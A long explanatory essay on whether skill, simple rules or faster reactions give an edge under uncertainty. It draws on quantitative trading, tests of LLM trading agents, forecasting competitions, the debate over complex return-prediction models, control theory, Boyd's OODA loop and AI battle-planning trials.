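Such a tiny lead is valuable because the exchange handles orders one at a time, so the first order takes the whole profit. Aquilina and colleagues expect that if exchanges instead grouped the orders that arrive within a short interval and settled them together, the races would disappear and the cost of trading would fall by 17%. The winners' advantage therefore depends on the market's design, and a regulator could remove it by changing the rules.

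### What the Medallion fund shows

Aquilina and colleagues also quote Robert Mercer, who once helped run the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". The firm's Medallion fund has perhaps the best record in investing. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports average returns of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* gives a compound rate of 63.3% after trading costs but before management fees, compared with 39.8% for someone who had timed the stock market perfectly.

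Mercer's figure could fit such a record. With equal bets at even odds, a trader who was right 50.75% of the time would need about 18,000 independent bets a year to have a 50% chance of 31 winning years in a row. That many bets is not absurd, since Medallion held thousands of short-term positions. But nobody outside the firm can check Mercer's figure, and real trades differ in size and payoff.

Outsiders can't tell how much of Medallion's record came from forecasting. The returns became public through a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, and PWL Capital (2020) notes that the firm's employees are legally bound to secrecy. Zuckerman, quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, gives much of the credit to cheap borrowing, which multiplies steady gains, along with better data and talented staff. Medallion is famous because it did better than thousands of other funds, so its record is evidence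 that such returns are possible but not a guide to what a clever investor should expect.

One episode suggests that turmoil can widen the gap between skilled investors. Bloomberg reported that Medallion gained more than 50% in the first three quarters of 2007, while the American mortgage market was collapsing. Goldman Sachs's Global Alpha, a rival computer-driven fund, lost more than 25% over the same months.

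### Why most funds lose to an index

Most professional investors do worse than a fund that holds every share in an index. *华尔街“选股神话”持续褪色* (龙, 2026) reports that 13% of American funds that pick large-company shares beat comparable index funds, after fees, over the ten years to June 2026, and 27% did over the final year. In Europe, the success rates were 11.9% over ten years and 28.4% over one (Gorbatikov and Garcia-Zarate, 2026, *European Active/Passive Barometer*).

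These funds can fall behind the market without being bad at forecasting. Investors together own the whole market, so their gains and losses relative to it cancel out before costs. Those who pay for research and trading therefore end up behind on average. A small disadvantage compounds just as a small edge does, which helps explain why success rates fall over longer periods.

Some funds seem to be better than others. If every European fund had the same disadvantage and luck were independent from year to year, a one-year success rate of 28.4% would imply a ten-year rate of about 4%. The actual ten-year rate was three times as high, though the reason could be lower fees or a favourable investment style rather than skill.

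The American figures also offer evidence on whether unpredictability helps skilled investors. In 2026 the differences between individual shares' returns were the largest in decades, so in theory a good stock picker had more to gain. But a few giant companies drove the index, the ten largest made up over 40% of it, and many managers thought it too risky to hold that much of them. Bond managers did better, with 66% of the largest actively managed funds of one common type beating their benchmark over the year.

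### What limits the profit from an edge

Buying pushes a price up, so a trader who buys more pays more. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, estimates this extra cost as the share's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading. Suppose traders exchange $100 million of a share a day, its daily volatility is 2%, and a trader correctly expects it to rise by 0.3%:

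| Size of order | Extra cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.1% | $500 |
| $1 million | 0.2% | $1,000 |
| $2.25 million | 0.3% | $0 |
| $4 million | 0.4% | −$4,000 |

The most profitable order is $1 million, and even then the trader loses two thirds of the edge because the order itself moves the price. Doubling the edge, to an expected rise of 0.6%, would let the trader buy $4 million and make $8,000, which is eight times the maximum profit with the smaller edge.

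By the same formula, a noisier market helps the trader if the edge grows enough with volatility. If volatility doubles and the edge stays at 0.3%, the maximum profit falls to $250. If the edge also doubles, because the trader predicts the same proportion of a larger movement, the maximum profit rises to $2,000.

Price impact also limits how much money a strategy can hold. Medallion had about $6 billion in 2007. If it had kept all its profits and continued to earn 63.3% a year, it would have held about $1.3 trillion by 2018. Instead, Renaissance capped the fund's size. According to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), the firm's other, larger funds did worse.

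Rivals reduce an edge further by finding the same pattern and trading on it first. Competitors tried for decades to imitate Medallion, but Fortune (2024) reports that it earned more than four times the return of the S&P 500 from 1988 to 2023. Secrecy probably helped. Public news loses its value much faster. Wang tested a rule that bought shares for a day after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when it could trade at that day's closing price, even on headlines published later that evening, but lost 0.07% when it had to wait for publication and trade at the next opening price.

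However, competition can't remove every edge. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything research could reveal, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then stop reflecting it. So prices must stay inaccurate enough for traders to earn back what they spend on research.

Suppose mispriced stocks offer $100 million a year in profit, which competing firms split equally, and research costs each firm $5 million a year. Firms will keep entering until there are 20, each just covering its costs. A firm that can do the same research for $2 million still makes $3 million a year. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, people who trade for reasons unrelated to a stock's value, such as needing cash, add noise that stops others from working out the researchers' knowledge from the price. More noise makes research more profitable, until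 the profits attract more researchers.

### Have AI traders found an edge?

Most tests of AI traders have been far too short to establish whether the traders have a small edge. Wang measured alpha, the return left after subtracting what the market and common investment styles would have earned. With one year of results, the standard error of alpha was typically about 7.2 percentage points. With that much noise, a trader with a true alpha of 3% a year would need about 23 years of results for that alpha to equal two standard errors.

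The best-known contest, Alpha Arena, lasted 17 days. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (新浪网, 2026) describes how six language models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money in autumn 2025. Qwen3-Max gained 22% and GPT-5 lost 63%, but the models could borrow up to 20 times their stake, and the contest had no baseline such as holding Bitcoin. In a second contest lasting about two weeks, only 6 of 32 results were profitable. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the median model made money in two of 11 such contests.

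Very high returns over a short period are also weak evidence of skill. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared trading agents with buying and holding in a two-month live test, and one agent trading Tesla shares had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47. The Sharpe ratio is the annual return above cash divided by its volatility, and a ratio of 1 over many years is respectable. Over two months, the ratio's standard error is about 2.4, and the test covered many combinations of agent and asset, so some were likely to do very well by luck. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested agents for 50 days and found that success in one market did not carry over to another.

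Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* that a trading method can make money in one period and lose it in the next. They tested 32 methods on 2025 data, and 23 of the 24 conventional machine-learning methods made money while Bitcoin fell 7.6%. They then ran eight of the best with simulated money from June to September 2026. Six lost money while Bitcoin rose 30%. The best method in the 2025 test, which had gained 72%, lost 9%. The language model Qwen gained 38%, but at Bitcoin's usual volatility, chance alone can easily move a portfolio by more than 20% in that time.

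Luck matters less in longer tests. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten models trade shares in large Chinese companies using past data from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden so the models couldn't rely on memory. Five beat the 36.9% gain from holding the index. But their gains came mostly from the market and from popular investment styles, and nine of the ten lost money through their choice of individual shares. Just over two years is long enough to reveal very poor choices, such as those that lowered one model's return by 78 percentage points, but not to confirm a small edge.

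Wang tested six small and medium-sized models in 91 runs through American markets in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%. The models' trades did about as well as randomly chosen shares from the same sector. The results suggest that these models had little or no edge on average, though Wang did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

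Some AI traders also broke the Kelly rule. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied several hundred agents trading cryptocurrency futures over 69 days, mostly with simulated money. Under the rule, a trader should stake less when prices swing more, unless the expected gain also rises, but the agents' median borrowing was five times their stake at every level of volatility. The typical loss per trade rose from 0.1% in the calmest conditions to 1% in the most volatile. Over a four-day comparison, the agents made money on 41% of trades, compared with 50% for ordinary human traders on the same exchange. Four days is too short to measure skill, but the failure to adjust stakes appeared across 6,400 trades.

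Professional funds that use AI have reported better results. *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026) reports that computer-driven funds in China beat human managers by more than 20 percentage points in 2025. This comparison covers only one year and doesn't show whether the funds beat an index. The funds may also have held similar shares, in which case hundreds of them would amount to only a few independent bets. Their assets more than doubled in less than a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan, and the article predicts that this crowding will make further gains harder.

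## When do simple rules match or beat sophisticated models?

Most professional stock pickers earn less than an index fund, which does no forecasting, largely because of their costs. But a crude rule can beat a sophisticated model even when research is free and computing power is unlimited, because a model that uses more information has more possible sources of error. Where this happens, being able to build the more elaborate model gives a strategist no advantage over someone who knows the crude rule.

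### Why ignoring information can help

Suppose a shop sells ten products whose true average monthly sales vary around 100, with a standard deviation of 5. Each product's sales also vary randomly from month to month, with a standard deviation of 20. The manager has four months of records and wants to estimate each product's true average.

The manager could use each product's own average. This is right on average, but four months is a small sample, so the expected squared error is 20²/4 = 100. The manager could instead use the overall average for every product. Ignoring the differences between products adds 5² = 25 to the expected squared error, but the overall average draws on all 40 records, so chance adds only 20²/40 = 10. The total is 35, about a third of the error from using separate averages.

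Statisticians call the systematic part of the error bias, and the part that depends on the luck of the sample variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the general formula:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Noise here means the random variation in next month's sales, which no forecast can remove. A flexible model usually has little bias but high variance, while a crude one has more bias but less variance. This is the bias–variance trade-off. Leaving out the noise, the expected squared errors in the shop are:

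| Months of records | Own average | Overall average | Best blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 65 | 63 |
| 4 | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| 15 | 27 | 28 | 15 |
| 48 | 8 | 26 | 7 |

The crude rule stays ahead until the 15th month. If monthly sales were twice as noisy, it would stay ahead until the 58th month, so unpredictability protects a manager who can only use the crude rule.

A better statistician would blend the two averages, giving a product's own average 22% of the weight after four months and 51% after 15. The best blend always beats both simpler methods, nearly halving the error at 15 months but improving on them only slightly when records are very scarce or very plentiful. Choosing the right weights requires knowing how much the products really differ compared with the noise, so statistical skill helps most when the manager has a moderate amount of data.

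Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same trade-off by fitting curves to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More flexible curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple fourth-degree polynomial predicted the other days best. They also made up a temperature pattern that followed a third-degree polynomial exactly. A second-degree curve predicted better than a tenth-degree curve, even though only the tenth-degree curve can match that pattern.

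### Gigerenzer's case for simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people often do well with rules of thumb, which he calls fast-and-frugal heuristics, because the rules ignore information. His argument depends on a distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and deep uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities or even all the possible outcomes. Roulette is a case of risk, so anyone can calculate the value of a bet, but people face deep uncertainty when they choose a career or start a war. Founding Fuel's *Gigerenzer’s simple rules* describes his research as a study of decisions made with limited time and information when the future is unknown.

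One of his heuristics, take-the-best, can guess which of two cities is larger:

1. Rank the available clues by how often each has pointed to the right city in the past.
2. Go down the list until a clue applies to only one of the two cities. For example, only one may have a football team in the top league.
3. Choose that city and ignore all the remaining clues.

An even simpler heuristic, tallying, counts the clues in favour of each option and gives them all equal weight. In 1999 Gigerenzer and two colleagues compared both heuristics with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting clues. They used 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known data best, but on new cases it was right about 68% of the time, compared with 69% for tallying and 71% for take-the-best. On average, take-the-best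 used 2.4 clues, while the other methods used 7.7.

These margins are small, and plain regression is a weak benchmark. Using it is like the shop manager's reliance on each product's own average, when a modern statistician would use something closer to the blend. But take-the-best also beat a neural network and several other machine-learning methods at predicting city sizes. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain that those methods estimate how the clues depend on one another, which adds variance when observations are few. When they changed take-the-best to account for these dependencies, its advantage disappeared.

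The heuristics don't work everywhere. According to early research cited by Gigerenzer and Brighton, tallying did well when the clues explained no more than half of the variation, when there were at most ten cases for each clue, and when the clues overlapped. In one artificial environment, take-the-best had no bias but still did worse than its more elaborate version. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, call the match between a rule and its environment ecological rationality.

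Some heuristics work by using feedback instead of prediction. A baseball player can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. The player reaches the right place without calculating where the ball will land.

### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Investors face a similar choice when they divide money among assets. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for showing how to get the highest expected return for a given level of risk. His method requires an estimate of each asset's expected return and volatility, and of the correlation between every pair, which makes 350 estimates for 25 assets. The simplest alternative, known as 1/N, puts an equal share into each asset and requires no estimates.

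DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. None of the models consistently beat 1/N on Sharpe ratio, on the risk-free return an investor would find equally attractive, or on the amount of trading required. Using figures typical of American shares, they estimated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

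Expected returns are the main difficulty. If an asset's volatility is 20% a year, 25 years of data still leave a standard error of 4 percentage points in its average annual return. That error can easily exceed the differences an investor hopes to exploit. An optimiser then puts too much money into assets whose past returns were high by chance.

Defenders of optimisation replied that the comparison was unfair. Benefits Canada, a trade magazine, argued that 1/N leaves out essential investment knowledge, and cited *In Defense of Optimization*, which attributed the poor results to estimating expected returns from only five or ten years of data. It found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares when the estimates came from longer histories, or even from plausible guesses. Other researchers improved the estimates, or combined an optimised portfolio with 1/N, as the shop manager might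 blend the two averages.

These improvements are hard to evaluate because researchers can test many rules and report the ones that win. If 13 rules were no better than 1/N, and each had an independent 5% chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one would look better is about 49%. Li addressed this problem by taking 13 rules that supposedly beat 1/N and testing them on many datasets instead of a few. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that 1/N is still hard to beat.

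The evidence shows that beating 1/N takes good estimates or good judgement about how far to trust bad ones, but not that 1/N is the best rule. Investors who use 1/N also need another way to choose which assets to include.

### What the forecasting competitions found

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions since 1982 to compare methods on data that entrants haven't seen. In the first, which used 1,001 time series such as company sales and economic statistics, complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. The same was true in the third, published in 2000, which used 3,003 series.

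Sophisticated methods did better in the fourth competition, in 2018, which had 100,000 series. One baseline averaged three versions of exponential smoothing, a simple method that gives the most weight to recent values. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than it. But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained on many series at once, and beat the baseline by nearly 10%.

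Machine learning won the fifth competition, in 2020, where entrants forecast daily sales of Walmart products. The winning entry, from an undergraduate with little forecasting experience, was about 22% more accurate than the best baseline, again a form of exponential smoothing. Most of the leading entrants trained one model on many related products. The bias–variance trade-off helps explain why this worked, since pooling the data reduces the variance that usually makes flexible models unreliable.

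Even so, only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the best baseline, exponential smoothing. Many of the teams that didn't beat it used far more sophisticated methods.

The sixth competition, in 2022–23, moved to financial markets. Teams had to estimate each asset's chances of finishing in the top fifth of returns, the next fifth and so on. Most did worse than a baseline that gave every asset a one-in-five chance of each result.

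Newer forecasting models train on huge collections of time series from many fields, then forecast unfamiliar series without further training. In 2025, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5 ranked well ahead of classical statistical methods on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark covering several fields. Such models weaken one of the main reasons for preferring a simple rule, because a user with only a short history can benefit from patterns in other people's data, but only if the new series resembles those the model trained on.

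### Is complexity a virtue in predicting returns?

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) argues that investors should use the largest model they can compute, even if it has far more parameters than there are observations. Traditional statistics would expect such a model to fail, because it can fit all the random noise in the past data.

*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) explains why a simple model might not forecast better than one with many more parameters. When the number of parameters is about equal to the number of observations, only one set of coefficients fits the past exactly. Those coefficients are often huge, so the forecasts swing wildly. With many more parameters, many sets fit exactly, and the method uses the one with the smallest coefficients. Adding parameters allows even smaller coefficients, which makes the forecasts steadier.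 A larger model can also come closer to the true relationship between the predictors and returns.

A toy example shows how this works. Suppose a model has seen only one month, when the market returned 2%, and describes each month by 100 features that are either +1 or −1. The smallest coefficients that fit that month exactly give the forecast

2% × (share of features that match − share that differ).

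If 90 of the 100 features match this month, the forecast is 1.6%. If the features match only by chance, the forecast is typically within about 0.2 percentage points of zero. With one feature, it would always be 2% or −2%. The extra features make the model's forecasts smaller for months unlike the one it was trained on.

Kelly and colleagues applied this approach to the American stock market from 1926 to 2020. They turned 15 standard predictors, such as interest rates, inflation and dividend yields, into as many as 12,000 random non-linear features. They trained the model on only 12 months of data at a time and used its forecasts to decide how much to invest. The gain over holding the market was equivalent to a Sharpe ratio of about 0.47, and the strategy cut its investment before 14 of 15 recessions. Most of the forecasts were poor when measured by squared error, the usual standard, but Kelly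 and colleagues argue that such forecasts can still be profitable.

### Where the profits came from

*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) argues that the model learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data. As in the toy example, its forecast is an average of past returns, weighted by how closely each past month resembles the present. Interest rates and dividend yields usually change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The result is a momentum strategy, which bets that recent returns will continue. When the predictors become volatile, no past month closely resembles the present, and the bets become smaller.

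Nagel wrote this strategy as a short formula, with weights that decline steadily over the past 12 months and shrink when the predictors are volatile. By itself, the formula earned statistically stronger returns than the 12,000-feature model. After he accounted for the formula, the large model's extra return fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

Nagel's most convincing test used artificial data in which good months tended to be followed by bad ones. A model that learned from this data should have bet against recent returns, but the large model kept betting on momentum and lost money. In another test, Nagel removed most of the useful information from the predictors but kept their slow movement and changing volatility, and the model's returns were nearly unchanged.

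Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found that an even simpler rule did almost as well. It invests in proportion to the average return of the past 12 months. The Sharpe ratios were:

| Period | Holding the market | 12-month average | 12,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

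Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors with random blocks from other periods, so that the predictors no longer lined up with the returns. About two thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the version with the real predictors.

Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi object for a different reason. In a passage quoted in Salas's *ML/AI Complexity Debate* (2025), they suggest that adding factors lets a model fit more complex patterns but makes each factor noisier on average, because the modeller estimates them all from the same data. The harm from noise can eventually outweigh the gain, so adding more factors can make a portfolio worse. The Oxford-Man Institute of Quantitative Finance summarises their result as an optimal level of complexity when a modeller observes only some of the relevant factors.

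### What remains of the case for complexity

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that these criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, its number of parameters, from its effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the method shrinks the coefficients. They also stress that limited data restrict what any model can learn. Kelly reports that larger models did better in other markets too, including bonds, commodities and currencies.

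Nagel's tests are strong evidence that a model cannot learn to time the market from 12 months of data. They are less informative about models trained on thousands of shares over many years. Nagel accepts that comparing many shares at once may let a model learn from a shorter period, though he thinks even several decades may be too short to learn very complex patterns.

Later work suggests that the benefit of complexity depends on how an investor uses it. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compared a model that used every available factor with one that selected a few from the same large set. As the set grew, the first model's returns levelled off, while the selective model's generally kept improving. The selective model had the higher Sharpe ratio only when it had more than 1,000 candidate factors for every month of data.

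Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea*, calculated how strong the predictable part of returns must be, relative to the noise, for a random-feature model to beat a forecast of zero. This threshold is higher when the relationship between predictors and returns changes over time. If the predictable part weakens after training, performance falls more for models with more features. Stronger shrinkage can protect against this, and Laguerre used the theory to choose the minimum amount. The resulting portfolios did substantially better than a simple strategy of betting against recent returns.

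A model can also fail even when there is a pattern to find. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) offers a way to estimate a lower bound on how predictable returns are, even when the available data are too limited for a model to forecast them well. Returns may therefore contain predictable patterns that nobody can yet use.

### Knowing which rule to use

Simple rules reduce a smarter strategist's advantage when data are scarce, noise is high and the rule suits the environment. They are also easy to copy, because people can use them without understanding why they work. A retailer that used exponential smoothing in the Walmart competition would have done better than most experts with elaborate models.

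But the smarter side can use the simple rule too, so simplicity usually brings the two sides level rather than putting the weaker one ahead, unless the stronger side insists on a complicated model where a simple rule works better. Both sides also have to choose which simple rule to use. For example, betting on the past 12 months' average return and holding the market are both easy to follow, but the first did better before 1975 and worse afterwards.

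Noticing that a rule has stopped working is harder still. If a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 stopped making money, an investor would need about 16 years of results before the shortfall reached two standard errors. An investor who understood why the strategy worked could look for changes in those causes instead of waiting for more results. The noise that makes a simple rule competitive also makes its failure hard to detect, which gives an advantage to whoever understands the rule better.

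Most of these tests also had no opponent trying to defeat the rule. A shop's customers don't change their habits to spoil its sales forecast, but a rival who knows that a general or poker player always follows the same rule can prepare for it.

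## What does reacting faster gain when plans fail?

A general who keeps following a rule that the enemy has worked out will eventually be caught by surprise, and so will a trader whose method has stopped working. They may not have been able to predict it, but they will lose less if they notice quickly and change course. This advantage doesn't depend on seeing far ahead, so it might survive in a world where nobody can. The commenter in the pinball debate went further and argued that a fast enough actor can manage with crude forecasts.

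### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose errors grow at a rate λ, and an actor needs a time τ to notice an error, decide what to do and do it. By the time the correction takes effect, the error has grown by a factor of

e^(λτ).

Compare an actor who needs an hour with one who needs a day, and assume that errors stop growing at 100 times their starting size:

| Growth rate λ, per day | Error after one hour | Error after one day | Slower actor's error ÷ faster actor's |
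|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 55 | 46 |
| 24 | 2.7 | 100 | 37 |
| 240 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

As instability increases, the faster actor's lead first widens and then disappears. The lead is greatest at a growth rate of about 4.6 per day, where the slower actor's errors just reach the cap and are more than 80 times as large as the faster actor's. At higher growth rates, the slower actor's errors stay at the cap while the faster actor's get larger, until they also reach the cap at about 110 per day.

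This result depends on the cap, because without it the lead would keep widening forever. Most real losses are capped, since a firm, for example, can't lose more than it has. The calculation also assumes that both actors start with the same error and that errors grow at a constant rate. More doubtfully, it assumes that reacting faster has no drawbacks and that every correction works perfectly.

### Sticks and plasmas

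A person can balance a one-metre stick on their palm even though nobody could forecast its position ten seconds ahead. Without correction, a lean would in principle grow by a factor of about 65 trillion in that time.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that the same exponential limits every possible controller. If the lean grows at a rate p and the person reacts after a delay τ, small errors in what the person sees cause movements of the stick that are, at worst, at least e^(pτ) times as large. No amount of cleverness gets below this limit. For a stick with its weight at the top, their formula gives:

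| Reaction delay | 1 m stick | 10 cm stick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 seconds (typical) | 2.6 | 20 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.9 | 153 |

The limit also depends on where the person looks. If they watch a point halfway up the one-metre stick and can't see the top, the limit at a typical delay rises from 2.6 to about 16. Reacting more than half a second later would raise it by the same amount. Someone who watches the wrong thing may therefore gain very little from reacting faster.

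Engineers face a much faster version of this problem in tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion research. The plasma tends to drift up or down, and the further it drifts, the faster it moves. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026) gives growth rates of 100 to 400 per second for DIII-D, an American tokamak, so a drift there can grow by a factor of 2.7 in a few thousandths of a second. On NSTX-U, another tokamak, a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second noticeably affects control.

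An actor who can't react quickly can sometimes arrange for things to go wrong more slowly. Larger machines and thicker metal walls slow the plasma's drift, because the moving plasma creates currents in the metal that resist its motion. Designers typically aim to keep the drift's growth rate, multiplied by the time those currents take to fade, below about 1.5. *Compact Experimental Negative TriAngUlarity Reactor (CENTAUR)* (2026), a design study, reports 0.36 for its proposed machine.

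People also combine fast and slow reactions. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, had volunteers steer along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jerked the wheel to imitate bumps. The error with both bends and bumps was roughly the sum of the errors with each alone. They infer that a fast, inaccurate reflex handles the bumps while slower, more accurate planning handles the bends, with little interference between the two. In their model, seeing the trail in advance offsets some of the delay, so foresight can make up for slowness when upcoming changes are predictable.

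### Boyd's decision cycle

The best-known military theory of reacting faster comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot who set it out in briefings from the 1970s onwards. He described a cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. For example, a pilot sees an enemy aircraft bank, recognises the start of a turn, chooses a response and moves the controls. By then the enemy has moved too, and the cycle begins again.

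Boyd recommended a faster tempo. One of his charts, reproduced by Slightly East of New (2010), a website about his ideas, advises operating at a quicker rhythm than the adversary because this makes one's own side look ambiguous. In the popular version of his OODA loop, whoever completes the cycle faster wins. The historian Martin van Creveld compared the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two by the opponent. INFORMS (2010), a society for operations researchers, calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an oversimplification of Boyd's work. According to Polk, in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, most of the American services used the loop's four steps just to describe how command works, and only the Marine Corps took up the fuller theory.

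Boyd's fuller theory centres on orientation. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing reproduced by Slightly East of New (2026), he wrote that orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". Orientation comes from a person's heritage, culture and experience as well as from current events. A commander who has misunderstood the battle will look in the wrong places and act on what they find there, however quickly they react.

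Slightly East of New (2014) quotes Boyd's practical conclusion that one should keep one's own picture matched to the world and stop the adversary from finding patterns that match the world. In the formula above, a quicker cycle shortens one's own delay τ, while deception and surprise raise the rate λ at which the opponent's picture goes out of date. If an opponent needs a day to react, raising λ from 1 to 4 makes that opponent's error 20 times larger.

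Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* gives an invented example in which side B has the faster cycle, but only side A can monitor how its opponent understands the situation. A keeps the initiative despite being slower. Unlike the popular version of the theory, which favours the quicker side, this version favours the side that understands more.

### Did faster cycles win the air war over Korea?

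Boyd's most famous evidence was the combat record of the American F-86 Sabre against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in the Korean War. The MiG climbed and accelerated better, yet Boyd said in 1977 that about 11 MiGs were lost for every Sabre. He attributed this to the Sabre's bubble canopy, which let its pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let the pilot switch quickly from one manoeuvre to the next.

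That score has not held up. Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, accepted the usual figure of ten to one in a 2021 book, then withdrew it after another historian corrected him. He reviews later estimates by Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, who argue that records of lost equipment are more reliable than pilots' claims, and by Thomas Cleaver. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* still gives a high figure:

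| Estimate | MiGs destroyed per Sabre lost |
|---|---|
| Boyd, 1977 | about 11 |
| Air Force museum | about 8 |
| Dildy and Thompson, all opponents | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson, two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
| Dildy and Thompson, all other opponents | 9.1 |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Many of the losses also had little to do with anyone's decision cycle. MiGs sometimes went into a spin at very high speed because of a design flaw. Between January and August 1952, two Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses during take-off or landing, when Sabres waited above their airfields. Soviet pilots weren't allowed to follow damaged Sabres out to sea, which saved some American aircraft.

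Dildy and Thompson's figures in the table show that the Sabre's advantage nearly disappeared against the best Soviet pilots, even though its canopy and controls were much the same whoever it fought. Training and experience evidently mattered far more than the features Boyd picked out. If his defenders answered that training and experience are what he meant by orientation, almost any victory would fit the theory, because they could always say that the winner had oriented better.

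A theory like this is very hard to test, because a fair test would require measuring both sides' orientation and speed before the fight and predicting the winner. The British officer Jim Storr questioned whether armies even have a cycle to measure. A division that took 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out would need at least 36 hours per cycle, yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster than that, because they kept observing while they acted.

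### Speed against mass, depth and patience

Boyd's other leading example was the German defeat of France in 1940. Germany attacked on 10 May, crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. The French launched a local counterattack near Sedan on the morning of 14 May, when German tanks were already across the river. A quicker counterattack might have hit the bridgehead while it was still weak.

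But the French were also badly placed. They expected the main attack further north and had sent their best mobile forces into Belgium and the Netherlands, so few reserves remained behind Sedan. This fits Boyd's emphasis on orientation better than it fits the popular emphasis on speed. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Germany gambled on where to attack and succeeded, and we can't tell from one campaign which explanation is right.

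When Germany invaded the Soviet Union a year later, it again moved faster than its opponent and surrounded whole armies. The Soviet Union lost far more men than France had, but it had more territory to retreat across and more reserves to call up, and it stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941. Territory and reserves give an actor more time to react because they let it survive larger errors. If an error grows exponentially, an actor who can survive it at 1,000 times its starting size has 50% more time to react than one who can survive it at only 100 times.

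Patience can help too. Robinson describes how China rotated its MiG units through Korea to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience, accepting that many would lose. Within four years its air force grew from a small group of trainees into a large jet force. Boyd counted wins in air combat, and by that measure the Chinese pilots were losing, but their government was using the war to train them.

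### Does AI make command faster or better?

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI planning tools in the second of its DASH exercises. Human staff produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked and contained subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

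Subtle mistakes take time to find. If an officer needed one minute to check each AI plan, the tools would be only about five times faster than the staff, and speeding them up further would hardly help. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts may be right, because people also make plenty of unworkable plans.

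In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people in the third exercise took about 19 minutes to plan and 48% of their plans were viable, while AI tools took less than a minute and the best of them reached 97%. The viability comparison sets the best tool from seven teams against typical human performance, and the organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, also reports faster decisions in a later experiment. These results measure the speed and quality of planning, which is only part of what decides a battle.

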